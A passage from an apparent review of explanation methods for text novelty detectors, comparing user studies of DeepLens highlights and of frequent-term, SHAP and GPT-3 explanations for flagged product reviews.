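| Fake news | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Average over the tasks** | | 1.25 | 3.54 |

Participants also reported fewer incorrect types with DeepLens (0.52 compared with 1.64) and rated their confidence higher (6.17 compared with 5.04 on a seven-point scale). The advantage was statistically significant in all four tasks, although the Wikipedia task accounted for about half of the average difference.

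The researchers credit the highlights with helping participants avoid incorrect types, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of individual features, because the baseline lacked both the groups and the highlights. Comments and recordings suggest that the groups mattered more. Of the 24 participants, 23 relied heavily on the groups, and 19 began with the word clouds. When explaining which tool they preferred, 17 mentioned the groups and 5 mentioned the highlights. Still, 18 agreed that the highlights were helpful.

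### Explaining flagged product reviews

Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, came closer to testing people's understanding of the detector. Their system looks for Amazon reviews that describe the wrong product or are too generic to be useful. It converts each review into an embedding and feeds it to an autoencoder trained on normal reviews. The novelty score is the reconstruction error. In the user study, the normal texts were reviews of chocolate bars, and the novel ones were reviews of coloured pencils, gaming mice, Bluetooth speakers and shoe insoles.

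The researchers compared three kinds of explanation:

- Frequent terms: a list of words common in reviews of chocolate bars but not in reviews of other products. A review counts as normal because it contains one of these words or a close equivalent, and as anomalous because it contains none.
- SHAP: the five words with the most influence on the detector's output.
- GPT-3: a written justification by a language model that received the review and the detector's verdict but had no access to the detector.

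Only SHAP measures how the words of a particular review affect the detector. The frequent-terms method can identify missing words, which ordinary highlights cannot, but the detector may not have used those words. GPT-3 was told to justify whichever verdict it received, so a sensible justification is not evidence that the detector reached its verdict that way.

The study involved 241 members of a university community, although the reported group sizes (78, 89 and 77) add up to 244. Participants first studied 20 reviews with the detector's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on 10 others. They studied the same 20 reviews again with one kind of explanation added, and repeated their predictions for the same 10. They then ranked all three kinds of explanation by usefulness for eight more reviews.

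| Explanation | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | Change in points | Average usefulness rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent terms | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| SHAP | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 | 1.7 |

None of the explanations clearly helped people predict the detector's verdicts. The standard error of each change is about 1.5 points, so the results for SHAP and GPT-3 are compatible with no effect. The decline for frequent terms is more than twice its standard error, but no group repeated the task without explanations, so fatigue could have contributed. Each participant predicted only ten verdicts, so one changed answer moved that participant's score by ten points.

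Participants ranked frequent terms as the most useful, even though the group that studied them had the largest decline in accuracy. The researchers suggest that people preferred explanations that looked more natural and familiar, and that SHAP might do better if presented differently. Users' preferences are therefore a poor measure of how much they learn from an explanation.

### Understanding the text or the detector

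The two user studies measured different benefits, so an explanation could help with one study's task and be useless for the other's. In the DeepLens study, participants had to describe what was new in a collection, and good topic words can help with that even if the detector didn't use them. In the product-review study, participants had to predict what the detector would do, which requires knowing something about the detector.

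Asking people to predict a detector's verdicts is also an imperfect test of an explanation when they can guess the verdicts from the text alone. People can easily tell that a review of a gaming mouse does not belong under chocolate bars, so participants may have followed their own judgement despite repeated instructions to imitate the detector. A better test would include cases where people and the detector disagree. For example, if a detector flags the review "Delicious!" only because it is short, a useful explanation should lead people to expect it to flag other short reviews too.

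A plausible highlight can make such a fault harder to notice. Suppose again that a detector flags rugby reports because of leftover HTML tags. DeepLens would probably highlight "scrum" and leave out the tags. The user would see that the report is about rugby and might wrongly conclude that the detector had recognised the new sport. A highlight based on the detector's score would be a less helpful summary but could reveal the fault.

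To measure both benefits, researchers could show one group no highlights, another topic highlights, and a third highlights derived from the novelty score. Each group would describe the flagged texts and then predict how specific edits would change the texts' scores. No study of text novelty detectors appears to have made this comparison. Developers can already avoid some of the confusion by labelling topic highlights "key words in this text" and using "words that raised the novelty score" only for attributions of that score.
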